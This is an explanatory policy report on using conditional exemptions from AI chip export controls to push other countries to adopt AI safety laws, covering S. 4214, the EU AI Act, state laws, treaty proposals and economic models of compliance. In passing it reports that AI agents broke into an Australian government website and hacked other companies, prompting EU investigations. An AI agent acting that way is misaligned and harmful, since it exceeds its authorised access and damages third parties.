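# Conditional exemptions as leverage to spread AI safety rules to other countries

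## What a conditional exemption is and what it would have to achieve for AI

A conditional exemption lifts a general restriction for countries that adopt rules judged equivalent to those of the country imposing it. Suppose a country called Arden makes nearly all of the chips that run large AI models, and requires developers to test dangerous models before release. Arden bans chip exports to every country, then exempts those whose laws require comparable tests. Another country, Belmark, has half-finished data centres and no such law. It can leave the data centres empty, look for another seller, or pass the law.

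The arrangement has six parts. Arden, the imposing country, must hold something that Belmark, the target country, needs and cannot easily buy elsewhere. Arden also needs a general restriction and an exemption from it. An equivalence test, made up of a standard ("comparable tests") and a procedure for applying it, determines whether Belmark's rules qualify. An institution has to run that procedure, and whom it answers to matters because a trade ministry under pressure from chipmakers may find equivalence where a safety regulator would not. Finally, Arden needs a way to withdraw the exemption if Belmark repeals its law or stops applying it, because otherwise Belmark has a reason to keep the law only until the chips arrive.

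Governments already run schemes like this in other fields. The European Commission's adequacy decisions let personal data flow to countries that protect it well enough, and the EU reduces its carbon border levy by any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. For AI safety, such schemes have only been proposed, for example in S. 4214, a US Senate bill. In late 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, described a broader "strategy of leverage", which would use American AI exports to bargain for geopolitical and technological concessions. It falls between a strategy of control, which keeps the technology among a few close allies, and diffusion, which sells it abroad as fast as possible. Supporters of leverage included promoters of international safety standards and foreign policy officials who wanted influence over countries such as the United Arab Emirates. These two groups want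 different concessions, and a government can't use the same leverage twice to win both.

### Four things it resembles

A conditional exemption uses only one side's rules as the standard, whereas under mutual recognition each side accepts the other's. Under an arrangement in force since 1998, for example, most goods that are legal for sale in New Zealand may also be sold in Australia, and vice versa. Neither country first closed its border to make the other change its rules.

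A plain sanction punishes a named party for its conduct. The US Entity List, for example, names companies and institutions whose activities the US government considers contrary to its security or foreign policy. A conditional exemption starts with a restriction on everyone, and the target country knows in advance which law it must adopt to have the restriction lifted. The distinction is less clear in practice. If the imposing country keeps rewriting the test so that one rival always fails, the exemption has in effect become a sanction on that rival.

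A government that turns down a conditional exemption loses access to something it could previously buy, whereas one that turns down aid offered in return for reform is no worse off than before. Most complaints of coercion are based on this difference. Conditional funding can also be used against safety rules. A US executive order of December 2025, for example, outlined limits on federal funding for American states with "onerous AI laws".

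The "Brussels effect", a term the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined in 2012, can spread rules abroad without any foreign government acting. A company that must meet strict rules in a large market often finds it cheaper to make one product for the whole world. It may then lobby at home for the same rules, so that local rivals bear the same costs. Bradford says the effect requires a large market, a capable regulator, a preference for strict rules, customers who cannot move away, and a product that is expensive to split by region. AI models partly meet the last condition. A developer that tests a model to meet EU rules has also tested the model it sells in Brazil. But it can also hold the model back from Europe, and then the EU's rules don't spread to other markets.

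### Chips, export controls and the foreign direct product rule

The supply of advanced AI chips depends on very few companies. A handful of mostly American firms, the largest of which is Nvidia, design them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and three companies in South Korea and the United States supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the Dutch firm ASML is the only provider of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An exemption is only as valuable as these suppliers' advantage over the next best alternative. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment judged that China was unlikely to export leading-edge chips because it could not make enough for its own use, but added that this might not last.

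Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system for AI chips. It keeps the list of controlled items and, before granting a licence, considers who will receive the item, in which country, and for what use. Other controls apply to particular buyers, particular uses, or the services that American citizens and companies may perform. The rules can differ by destination, which a conditional exemption requires. For example, the controls of October 2022 barred sales of high-end AI chips to any entity operating in China.

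Most allies' export controls, by contrast, grew out of multilateral agreements against the spread of weapons, above all the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members, including Russia, add items by consensus, which can take up to three years. Its founding document also rules out controls directed against any one state. An AI exemption scheme would therefore have to rest on national law or on an agreement among a smaller group of countries.

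The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad if they, or the equipment that made them, are the direct product of American technology or software. A chip made in Taiwan on American machinery can therefore need a US licence to be shipped to a third country. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any US-origin integrated circuit. Chips made with American machines counted as US-origin, so on CSIS's reading the rule covered effectively every chip in the world. The MATCH Act, a US bill on chipmaking equipment, would build on the same extraterritorial reach.

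No ally has a meaningful equivalent of the rule, although China has written extraterritorial powers into its export law. American reach still has limits. After the 2022 controls, one US official told Reuters that unilateral measures "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". The EU cannot impose controls on semiconductor technology, but its member states can, on grounds of public security or human rights. The Dutch government did so for chipmaking equipment in June 2023.

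### The AI safety rules that exist in December 2026

Only a few places have binding duties in force that are meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, and the EU's AI Act is the broadest set. Much of the Act concerns particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, and the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. The part most relevant to catastrophic harm covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

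The United States has three state AI safety laws and no national one. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires an independent audit. Legislators in California and New York considered outside evaluation but dropped it.

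South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (Kim 2026, ZDNet Korea) describes the act's safety article, which requires companies to find, assess and reduce risks, set up a system for handling accidents, and submit the results to the science minister. The duty applies only to systems that were trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, use state-of-the-art technology, and are likely to have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights. Australia announced its own plan to legislate in November, after OpenAI notified the government that an AI agent had broken into a government website. China has no single AI statute and relies on narrower instruments, chiefly the 2023 measures on generative AI, which give content control at least as much priority as safety.

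| Jurisdiction | Stage | Who bears the duties | Outside check on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The Commission can evaluate the model and restrict its sale |
| California | In force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Optional audit; developers disclose whether they used one |
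| New York | Takes effect in 2027; company registration has begun | Large frontier developers | Optional audit, as in California |
| Illinois | Signed July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Compulsory independent audit |
| South Korea | In force since January 2026 | Operators of systems that meet all three conditions | Results go to the science minister |
| China | In force since 2023 | Providers of public generative AI services | Security assessment and filing for services that can sway opinion |
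| Australia | Plan announced November 2026 | Frontier companies doing business there | Independent assessment and a new regulator, both planned |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine state bills, international codes and company proposals as they stood in June 2026. Four duties recur: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's risks, and reduce them. The differences are in scope. American bills define a catastrophe by deaths (more than 50 to 100) or damage above $1 billion, whereas the EU includes rights violations, environmental harm and large-scale manipulation. The EU also sets a lower computing threshold and can designate smaller models directly.

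An equivalence test built on the four shared duties would be easy to pass because it would require little that leading developers do not already do. CSIS observes that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. California would fail a test built on the whole EU regime. The EU has also not finished its own benchmark for compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission has not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice fills the gap, but following it does not bring the legal presumption of compliance that a standard would.

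This overlap also arose without anyone offering an exemption, through companies' habits, imitation between legislatures and perhaps the Brussels effect. If an exemption scheme began tomorrow and five more countries passed similar laws, some of those countries would probably have done so anyway.

### A supplier without a law of its own

The United States has the largest share of the leverage that comes from chips, but it has no national rule for other countries to match, only drafts in Congress. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a bipartisan House draft that would suspend state laws for three years. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would create a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Democrats are due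 to control both chambers from January. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think a federal standard is possible, but they expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election.

Until such a law passes, the American government would need another source for the exemption's standard. It could use the state laws, but the administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which would make it hard to ask the Emirates to copy one. It could write a standard into the export rule itself, but foreign developers would then have duties that American developers do not, which gives target countries good grounds to refuse and to challenge the rule before a trade tribunal. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to government testing before release, but these agreements don't help much because they are voluntary.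 The stronger course is to pass a domestic law first, or to put the law and the exemption in one bill.

Europe, by contrast, already has the AI Act, but its control over the chip supply depends on Dutch export licences. Its main leverage is access to its market. The Act already applies to any company that sells a model there, whatever the law in the company's home country. A foreign government that copied the Act would therefore not free its companies from any of the Act's requirements.

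### Three measures of success

The simplest measure of success is whether the target country passes a law. Anyone can check this, and supporters of a scheme will be tempted to use no other measure.

A second measure is whether the country applies the law. Paper compliance, where a country passes a law to qualify for an exemption and then leaves it unused, would satisfy the first measure but not this one. Even countries that legislated of their own accord find application slow. South Korea is putting guidance ahead of penalties in its law's first year, according to Shim (2026), *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, and lawyers there still complain that it is unclear who bears which duties, according to Kim (2026), *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. The EU has moved fairly quickly, although it began enforcement with a model-evaluation unit of 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement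 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Its AI Office sent developers their first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other companies, and lawyers were disputing whether the Act reached that far, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. An equivalence test would catch much of this if it covered staff, requests and investigations, but none of it if it covered only statutes.

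The third measure, whether risk falls, matters most and is the hardest to observe. The number of reported incidents is an unreliable guide because it rises when a law first requires companies to report them. A country could also adopt a law that has no effect there. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered companies that supply computing power. A country with large data centres but no frontier developer could therefore copy SB 53 word for word and qualify for the chips without binding any company. The chips might also increase the risk. Supporters of strict control told the Carnegie Endowment in 2024 that exporting large computing clusters could bring new competitors into the race for advanced AI and leave every developer less room for testing.

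## Bills and proposals that would exempt countries with equivalent AI rules

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, would make the sale of AI chips depend on the laws of the buyer's country. The bill is mostly about construction in the United States. Section 3 would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres there until Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions. Section 4 would use the same list to decide which other countries may buy American hardware. Researchers have published more complete designs, with international inspectors and rules for expelling members, but these are not draft laws.

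### The export ban in S. 4214

Section 4 would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of "computing infrastructure hardware" for AI uses to any country without "comparable" laws, and to any person there. The ban would also cover transfers within a foreign country and re-exports from one foreign country to another, so a dealer in a qualifying country could not ship the chips to a neighbour without comparable laws.

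The definition of hardware includes semiconductors, integrated circuits and every product that contains one, such as a washing machine. But the ban covers hardware only if it is for an AI data centre, or otherwise for training or deploying AI models "at scale". An export officer would need to know how the buyer plans to use the hardware, because the same server can run a bank's accounts or a chatbot. No clause defines "at scale". Section 3 defines an AI data centre either by its use or by its equipment (more than 20 megawatts of power, together with high-powered server racks or liquid cooling), but that definition applies only to section 3.

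This leaves two ways around the ban. First, a country that could not buy chips could buy the machines to make its own, unless other controls, such as those in the MATCH Act, prevented it. Those machines contain integrated circuits, but they would go to a chip factory rather than an AI data centre. Second, a developer could rent computing power in a country that qualifies, since no hardware would cross a border.

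To escape the ban, a country needs laws comparable to those that section 3 describes:

- government review and approval of AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- measures that give workers a share of the economic gains, by preventing job losses and spreading the wealth of AI companies;
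- conditions on new data centres, which must not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or take subsidies, and must provide union jobs and have the consent of nearby communities.

Of the bill's conditions, only the approval duty is an AI safety rule. A country that tested every model strictly but subsidised its data centres could still lose access to chips. The other conditions fit Sanders's wider aims. In the press release *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, he objected to letting a handful of billionaires reshape the economy and democracy. But each extra condition gives a target country another reason to refuse and does little to prevent a catastrophe. Some are also hard to apply abroad. The clause on wealth, for example, refers to sharing it with "the people of the United States". A Korean law would presumably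 share it with Koreans, and whoever applied the test would have to decide whether that was equivalent.

A foreign country would not have to copy the moratorium. Section 4 refers only to the list of laws, so a country that had those laws could buy American chips and build data centres while American companies could not. The first country to qualify would have few rivals for the hardware, which is a much larger reward than an export ban alone would create. Sanders may not have intended this.

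The bill leaves out several parts of a working exemption. It does not define "comparable" or set out a procedure for comparing laws, including any application, deadline, published reasons or appeal. The Secretary of Commerce, rather than a safety regulator, would decide by default. The bill lets the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, demand written answers and inspect data centres domestically, but it provides no similar powers for checking another country's claims. The ban applies to any country that does not "have in effect" the required laws, so a country that repealed its law would automatically lose the exemption. However, a country that kept its law but never applied it would probably remain exempt.

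The ban would take effect on enactment, when the United States might not yet have any of the laws on the list. In that case, the Commerce Department would have to compare foreign statutes with a description of laws Congress had not yet written. This is possible in principle, but the description doesn't specify a computing threshold, tests or a regulator.

### Which countries would qualify

On a strict reading, probably no country would qualify for an exemption. South Korea's law does not make developers wait for approval before releasing a model. The European Commission's power to restrict sales comes closer to such a requirement, but developers can still release a model in Europe without prior approval.

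China may come closest on this point. Its security assessments of AI services serve content control at least as much as safety, but a loose reading of "comparable" might still favour China over South Korea. Even if China were exempted, existing controls on chip sales to it would continue, because Section 4 adds a ban without lifting any others.

The United Arab Emirates would have to change more to qualify. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, named it and Saudi Arabia as large importers of AI chips that had no effective rules for frontier AI. The Emirates would need an approval regime, a scheme for sharing AI wealth, and data-centre rules that include union labour and a local veto. Its government might refuse such extensive demands and look for another supplier.

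If the Commerce Department read the bill strictly, it would have to immediately stop exports of AI hardware to nearly every country. Suppliers would lose their foreign customers before any foreign legislature had time to respond, and those customers would have good reason to pay for alternatives. If the department read the bill loosely, it could accept almost any foreign law it chose. A better draft would make approval before release the only condition for foreign countries, name a safety regulator to apply the test, and delay the ban for a year or two.

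The bill has made little progress. Sanders is the sole sponsor, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee on the day he introduced it. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* reported that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was expected to introduce a companion bill in the House. S. 4214 will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

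### A ban on superintelligence with no exemption

Sanders returned to export controls in September, in a bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, proposes to outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Its international clause would commit the United States to pursue agreements, coordination with allies and "policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

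The summary contains no exemption or equivalence test, so a foreign government could not tell from it which law to pass to keep its access to chips. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the new department would have to work with the State Department to seek agreements on a ban, and such an agreement could later include an exemption. Unlike S. 4214, the bill would create a domestic regime. Companies would submit their plans to the department before development and need its final approval before public deployment. If Congress passed both bills, the Commerce Department would have an American approval law to compare with foreign ones.

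Critics have focused on the ban itself. The think tank ITIF (2026) called it a profound mistake because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill, as currently summarized, only mentions a conditional exemption, but one could partly answer that objection by giving other countries a reason to adopt similar rules before anyone has negotiated a treaty.

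Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September, when it did not yet have a number. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. It too would have to be reintroduced in January.

### Four designs by researchers

Outside Congress, researchers have worked out the missing procedures, mostly by borrowing from aviation, shipping and nuclear power. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than companies, as meeting international standards. Members would restrict trade in AI products and inputs with uncertified countries. The researchers limited the proposal to civilian AI, partly because they expected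 military arms control to be slower and harder.

Two other designs are based on the chip supply. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) describes three commitments for the United States, its allies and most other states willing to join: regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and stop non-members from undermining either effort. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars countries from exporting nuclear material to states that have not accepted the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agreement would apply the same rule to the most advanced AI chips, with a new International AI Agency in place of the IAEA.

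The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would pause AI development if safety institutes found that the risks had become unacceptable, according to the Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind the proposal. Unlike the conditions in the three schemes above, this one does not decide which countries get an exemption. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) set out the treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* after reviewing earlier proposals. They consider trade and benefit-sharing the two most promising incentives for joining, but their list of treaty provisions contains no trade restriction on countries that stay out.

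| Proposal | What members withhold | What a country must match | Who judges | How a country loses access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4214 | Computing hardware for AI data centres or AI at scale | Approval before release, gains for workers, conditions on data centres | Commerce Department, by default | It repeals its laws |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not specified, beyond "export controls" | No equivalence test | Nobody named | No exemption to lose |
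| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | Access to markets for AI products; optionally chips and other inputs | International standards and the capacity to enforce them | International AI Organization | It loses its certificate |
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | AI chips; possibly cloud computing and model weights | Safety regulation, benefit-sharing, nonproliferation | International inspectors and other members | The members expel it |
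| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips | International safeguards and chip tracking | International AI Agency helps to monitor | It falls out of compliance, with reassessment if it returns |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Nothing specified | Audits, reporting, and a pause if risks are unacceptable | Safety institutes, which judge models | Not specified |

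### What members could withhold

Trager and colleagues first propose that members refuse to import AI products whose supply chains run through uncertified countries. This leverage grows with each large market that joins, and it would still work if the United States lost its lead in chips. But it is difficult to apply, because customs officers cannot tell which AI model helped design a car, although they can find a chip in a crate. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and think export-control law will have to evolve to deal with it.

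The chip proposals are easier to police because they involve fewer goods and fewer countries. Belfield estimates that the relevant chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips, and only the five countries that host most of the supply chain would have to take part. He also points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because each generation goes out of date within a few years or even months. Belmark would therefore have to keep its law after the first delivery to get next year's chips.

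This leverage is stronger over training models than over running them. Trager and colleagues note that running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so a country that lost its access could still run models on the chips it had. Belfield's case also depends on better models continuing to need more computing power. He says the proposals would be much less attractive if developers found far more efficient algorithms or learned to spread training across many sites.

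O'Keefe would allow controls on the weights of dangerous models and on large amounts of cloud computing. The cloud controls would close the rental route that S. 4214 leaves open. O'Keefe also proposes a reward for joining, in which the countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits with other members, perhaps through subsidised access to models, dedicated computing capacity, help in adapting models to local needs, or cash. Joining would then bring a government something new as well as preserve what it had, which weakens the complaint of coercion. He worries that a country could collect chips and model weights and then leave. That risk depends on the form of the reward, because members can cut off a hosted model in a day but can't recall weights or money.

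### What a country would have to match

Trager and colleagues give the most detailed standard. They sketch three kinds of licence, which each country would issue under its own law:

- for models that use more than a set amount of computation in training, with evaluations by the developer or a third party and controls on access after release;
- for companies that train such models, which would have to show that their systems are secure;
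- for data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers and would have to account for the chips they bought.

Laws like SB 53 bind nobody in a country that has data centres but no frontier developer. The data-centre licence applies in such a country, and Belfield's requirement to track chips has a similar effect. S. 4214 sets many conditions on data centres but does not require their operators to check who is using the chips, or for what.

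Any such standard has to set a computing threshold, and the proposals disagree widely. Scholefield and colleagues found suggested thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ computing operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Trager and colleagues offered 10²⁴ as an example in 2023 and expected regulators to adjust it. South Korea's safety duties begin at 10²⁶, so a Korean developer could use fifty times Trager's figure and have no duties under the safety article. An equivalence test with a fixed threshold below 10²⁶ would fail South Korea for this reason alone. A more flexible test would depend on whether the Korean rule covers the models that are dangerous today. That is a better test, but it gives whoever judges equivalence more discretion.

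The state of AI testing also limits what inspectors can verify. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. Inspectors can therefore check that a country tests its models and acts on the results, but not that every approved model is safe. O'Keefe calls the content of the standards an open question. He would limit them to preventing global catastrophes and leave models without dangerous capabilities to each country's own policy.

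Other politicians want to attach different conditions to the same chips. In May 2026 the Office of Sen. Banks (2026) described a bill that would speed up exports to allies for trusted American companies that meet security and ownership standards. The Commerce Department would also have to certify that buyers will not help the military or intelligence services of adversaries. None of these conditions concerns a country's AI safety law, so if Congress chose this approach, an ally could get its chips quickly without passing any safety rule and would have less reason to accept a conditional exemption later.

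### Who would judge, and who would enforce

Under S. 4214, one country would judge the rest. The researchers prefer an international judge, or at least an international standard. Trager and colleagues model their proposal on civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and the US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet them and can bar the airlines of those that do not. Their AI organisation would examine both a country's laws and its ability to enforce them, so a law that the country cannot enforce should fail. It could also inspect companies on behalf of small countries that cannot afford a regulator.

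Secrecy makes this harder for AI than for aircraft. To write good standards, the organisation's staff might need to know how leading companies train their models, which rival governments would also like to know. Trager and colleagues would therefore let home governments inspect their own companies. They would also borrow the IAEA's methods for handling intelligence, such as restricting files to a few staff and punishing leaks, which they expect to help but not to solve the problem. Leaving inspections to home governments would mean that the countries with the most dangerous models had the least outside inspection, and the organisation would have to certify the United States partly on trust.

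O'Keefe proposes combining inspections by an international body, reviews by other members, and powerful states' own intelligence and diplomacy. He doubts this will be enough if governments are lenient with their national champions or build frontier AI themselves. He is also unsure whether inspectors can verify compliance at an acceptable cost, and points out that arms control bodies are often short of money.

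Trager and colleagues offer a stronger version of certification to deal with members that would rather not enforce the rules. In the basic version, as Harack explained in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (2024), each member chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. In the stronger version, a country must write those restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. Suppose Belmark joins and Corland does not. Belmark must restrict its AI trade with Corland. If it repeals the restriction to keep a good customer, it risks losing its certificate and its access to every other member.

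Under the strong version, punishment happens by default, and a government that wants to spare Corland has to persuade the other members to change the rules. Normally, a government that wants to punish a rule-breaker has to persuade others to share the burden, and each would prefer to leave it to someone else. The strong version is harder to start, however, because founding members must commit to losing trade with countries they cannot yet name. Trager and colleagues suggest some lead time before the requirement applies. They also warn that if a key market left, a chain of others could follow, and the agreement would then shrink to the basic version or collapse.

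They support the general idea with a 2022 review by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. Those treaties covered subjects other than AI, so the finding supports an AI scheme only indirectly.

### How such a scheme could start, and whether it needs China

Belfield puts the steps in nearly the opposite order to S. 4214. Governments would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owner in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies. They would then record everyone who has held each chip, with random audits, and security features would later be added to the chips themselves. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the agreement only in the last phase. This order makes sense, since a ban on sales to one country means little if nobody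 can tell whether chips from another country ended up there. But Belfield says the whole structure may take years or decades, and that the IAEA needed thirteen years to settle its model agreement on inspections.

Belfield lists three objections to his own plan. It would reward smuggling and the development of rival chips, though he thinks existing export controls already do so and that, in 2024, diversion was small and self-sufficiency at least years away. It could look arrogant for some countries to decide what others may own, a criticism also made of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could also antagonise China, but he replies that current controls shut China out entirely, whereas his agreement would give it a way back in. That reply is fair for a country that already faces a ban, but less persuasive for the Emirates or Saudi Arabia, which would face a new condition on chips they already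 import.

The researchers disagree about whether China has to take part. Belfield expects an agency made up of American allies, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the chip controls and fears of espionage. O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be for democracies only. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty can be effective only if both the United States and China join. Barten, who co-wrote the proposal, said in Time in November 2024 that getting China and others to accept and enforce it would be a major geopolitical challenge. The chip-producing allies could start a Secure Chips Agreement among themselves, but Chinese developers would not be bound by its rules unless their government decided access to the chips was worth the inspections.

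## What formal models and experiments predict about who joins

A government weighing the burden of inspections against the value of chips also has to guess what other governments will do. Each government has a reason to wait, because a country that makes its developers test dangerous models protects people everywhere but bears the whole burden itself. It does best if other countries adopt the rule and it does not. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and much of their work on it concerns climate change.

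Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimated how much free-riding lowers carbon prices. In his simplest model, a government that considers only its own citizens sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage per ton of emissions multiplied by its country's share of world output. If a ton does $25 of damage worldwide, a country with a tenth of world output charges $2.50. Using countries' actual sizes, he estimates that the average price would be about 12% of the level that is best for all countries together.

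This is less of a problem for some AI rules. For example, a law against AI-assisted fraud mostly protects the people who live under it. Rules against catastrophes are closer to the climate case, because a small country would bear only a small part of the harm from an engineered pandemic, even if one of its own companies had built the AI model used to create it.

Theorists call an agreement stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining (*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, 2026). When Nordhaus applied a similar test to identical countries, the only stable groups had two or three members, however many countries there were. Larger groups agree on a higher carbon price, which is further from what each member would choose alone, so leaving becomes more tempting as the group grows. Nordhaus also cites a review of existing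 treaties by Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, which found that very few had made countries do much more for a global public good than they would have done anyway. Those few used penalties from outside the treaty's own subject, such as trade restrictions.

### When a target country adopts the rule

A conditional exemption is one such penalty. Suppose Arden withholds its chips from Belmark until Belmark requires safety tests. Belmark gains by adopting the rule if

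B + p(1 − s)V > C

where:

- B is Belmark's own benefit from the rule, such as fewer accidents at home;
- p is the chance that Arden carries out its threat;
- s is the share of the withheld chips that Belmark can get elsewhere;
- V is the value of those chips to Belmark;
- C is the cost of the rule, including any business it drives away.

The term p(1 − s)V is the loss Belmark can expect if it refuses. With invented values of B = 1, p = 0.8, V = 10 and C = 4, Belmark refuses when there is no threat, because a benefit of 1 does not cover a cost of 4. With the threat, if it can replace 30% of the chips, the left side is 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.6, and it adopts the rule. If it can replace 70%, the left side is 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 = 3.4, and it refuses. Belmark switches from adopting to refusing once the share it can replace passes 62.5%.

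Even when Belmark can replace 70% of the chips, Arden could win it over by bringing the cost of the rule below 3.4, for instance by dropping conditions that have little to do with safety. Arden could also lower s by persuading the other supplier to apply the same restriction, as members of Belfield's agreement would.

The cost C is also partly political. If voters resent a foreign demand, a government that gives in may lose votes at the next election. If they already want the rule, foreign pressure may help their government overcome opposition from industry. In the example with s = 0.3, resentment that added more than 2.6 to C would lead the government to refuse the rule instead of adopting it. A survey experiment could measure voters' reaction by describing the same safety law to two random groups and telling only one that a foreign government had demanded it. But public opinion is only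 one of the things a government considers, and some large buyers of chips, such as the Emirates, do not have elected governments.

### What the threat costs the country that makes it

Belmark also has to judge whether Arden would carry out its threat. A ban would cost Arden's chipmakers their sales to Belmark, so they will lobby against it. The more chips Belmark buys, the more both sides lose from a ban, so Arden is often reluctant to carry out a threat that would hurt Belmark badly. With s = 0.3, Belmark adopts the rule only if it puts p above about 0.43. A rival supplier weakens the threat by giving Belmark an alternative and by making Arden more reluctant to impose a ban, since the lost orders would help pay for the rival's next factory.

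Chips give Arden two advantages. When they are scarce, its companies can sell Belmark's share to other buyers at about the same price. A ban also does some good even if Belmark does not change its law, because it reduces the computing power of a country that has no safety rules. By contrast, a tariff on a polluting country's cars does not make its power stations cleaner.

### Passing the law and leaving it unused

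Belmark can also pass the law and never apply it. Suppose that this costs nothing, that Arden's inspectors notice with probability q, and that Arden then carries out its threat with probability p, as before. Belmark then applies the law only if B + qp(1 − s)V > C. With s = 0.3 this becomes 1 + 5.6q > 4, so the inspectors must detect non-enforcement more than 54% of the time.

With s = 0.7, even perfect inspection would not get Belmark to apply the law. The burden of applying it exceeds the gain at home by 3, while the expected loss from a sham that is certain to be detected is only 2.4. Belmark would still pass the law, because passing it without applying it carries no burden and might let Belmark keep its chips. A count of statutes would then include Belmark as a success, although it would have refused the real rule. Paper compliance should therefore be most common where the leverage is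 weakest.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a similar problem among AI companies and the private regulators that might inspect them. Companies see how much a regulator has invested in detection, then decide whether to work safely. If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe work, companies adjust to the regulators' effort and the regulators lose their reason to improve. The paper proposes paying regulators except when they miss something they should have caught. By analogy, Arden should not judge its inspectors by the number of exemptions they revoke. The analogy is limited because a regulator in the model can slow down a company it catches, whereas a state can turn inspectors away at the border.

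### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known model of a conditional trade penalty is Nordhaus's climate club. Members agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can reach through a tax, tradable permits or both. They put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members and no penalty on one another. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions, using 2011 data on output, emissions and trade. For each of 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, he looked for stable groups, meaning that no set of countries could gain by changing sides together.

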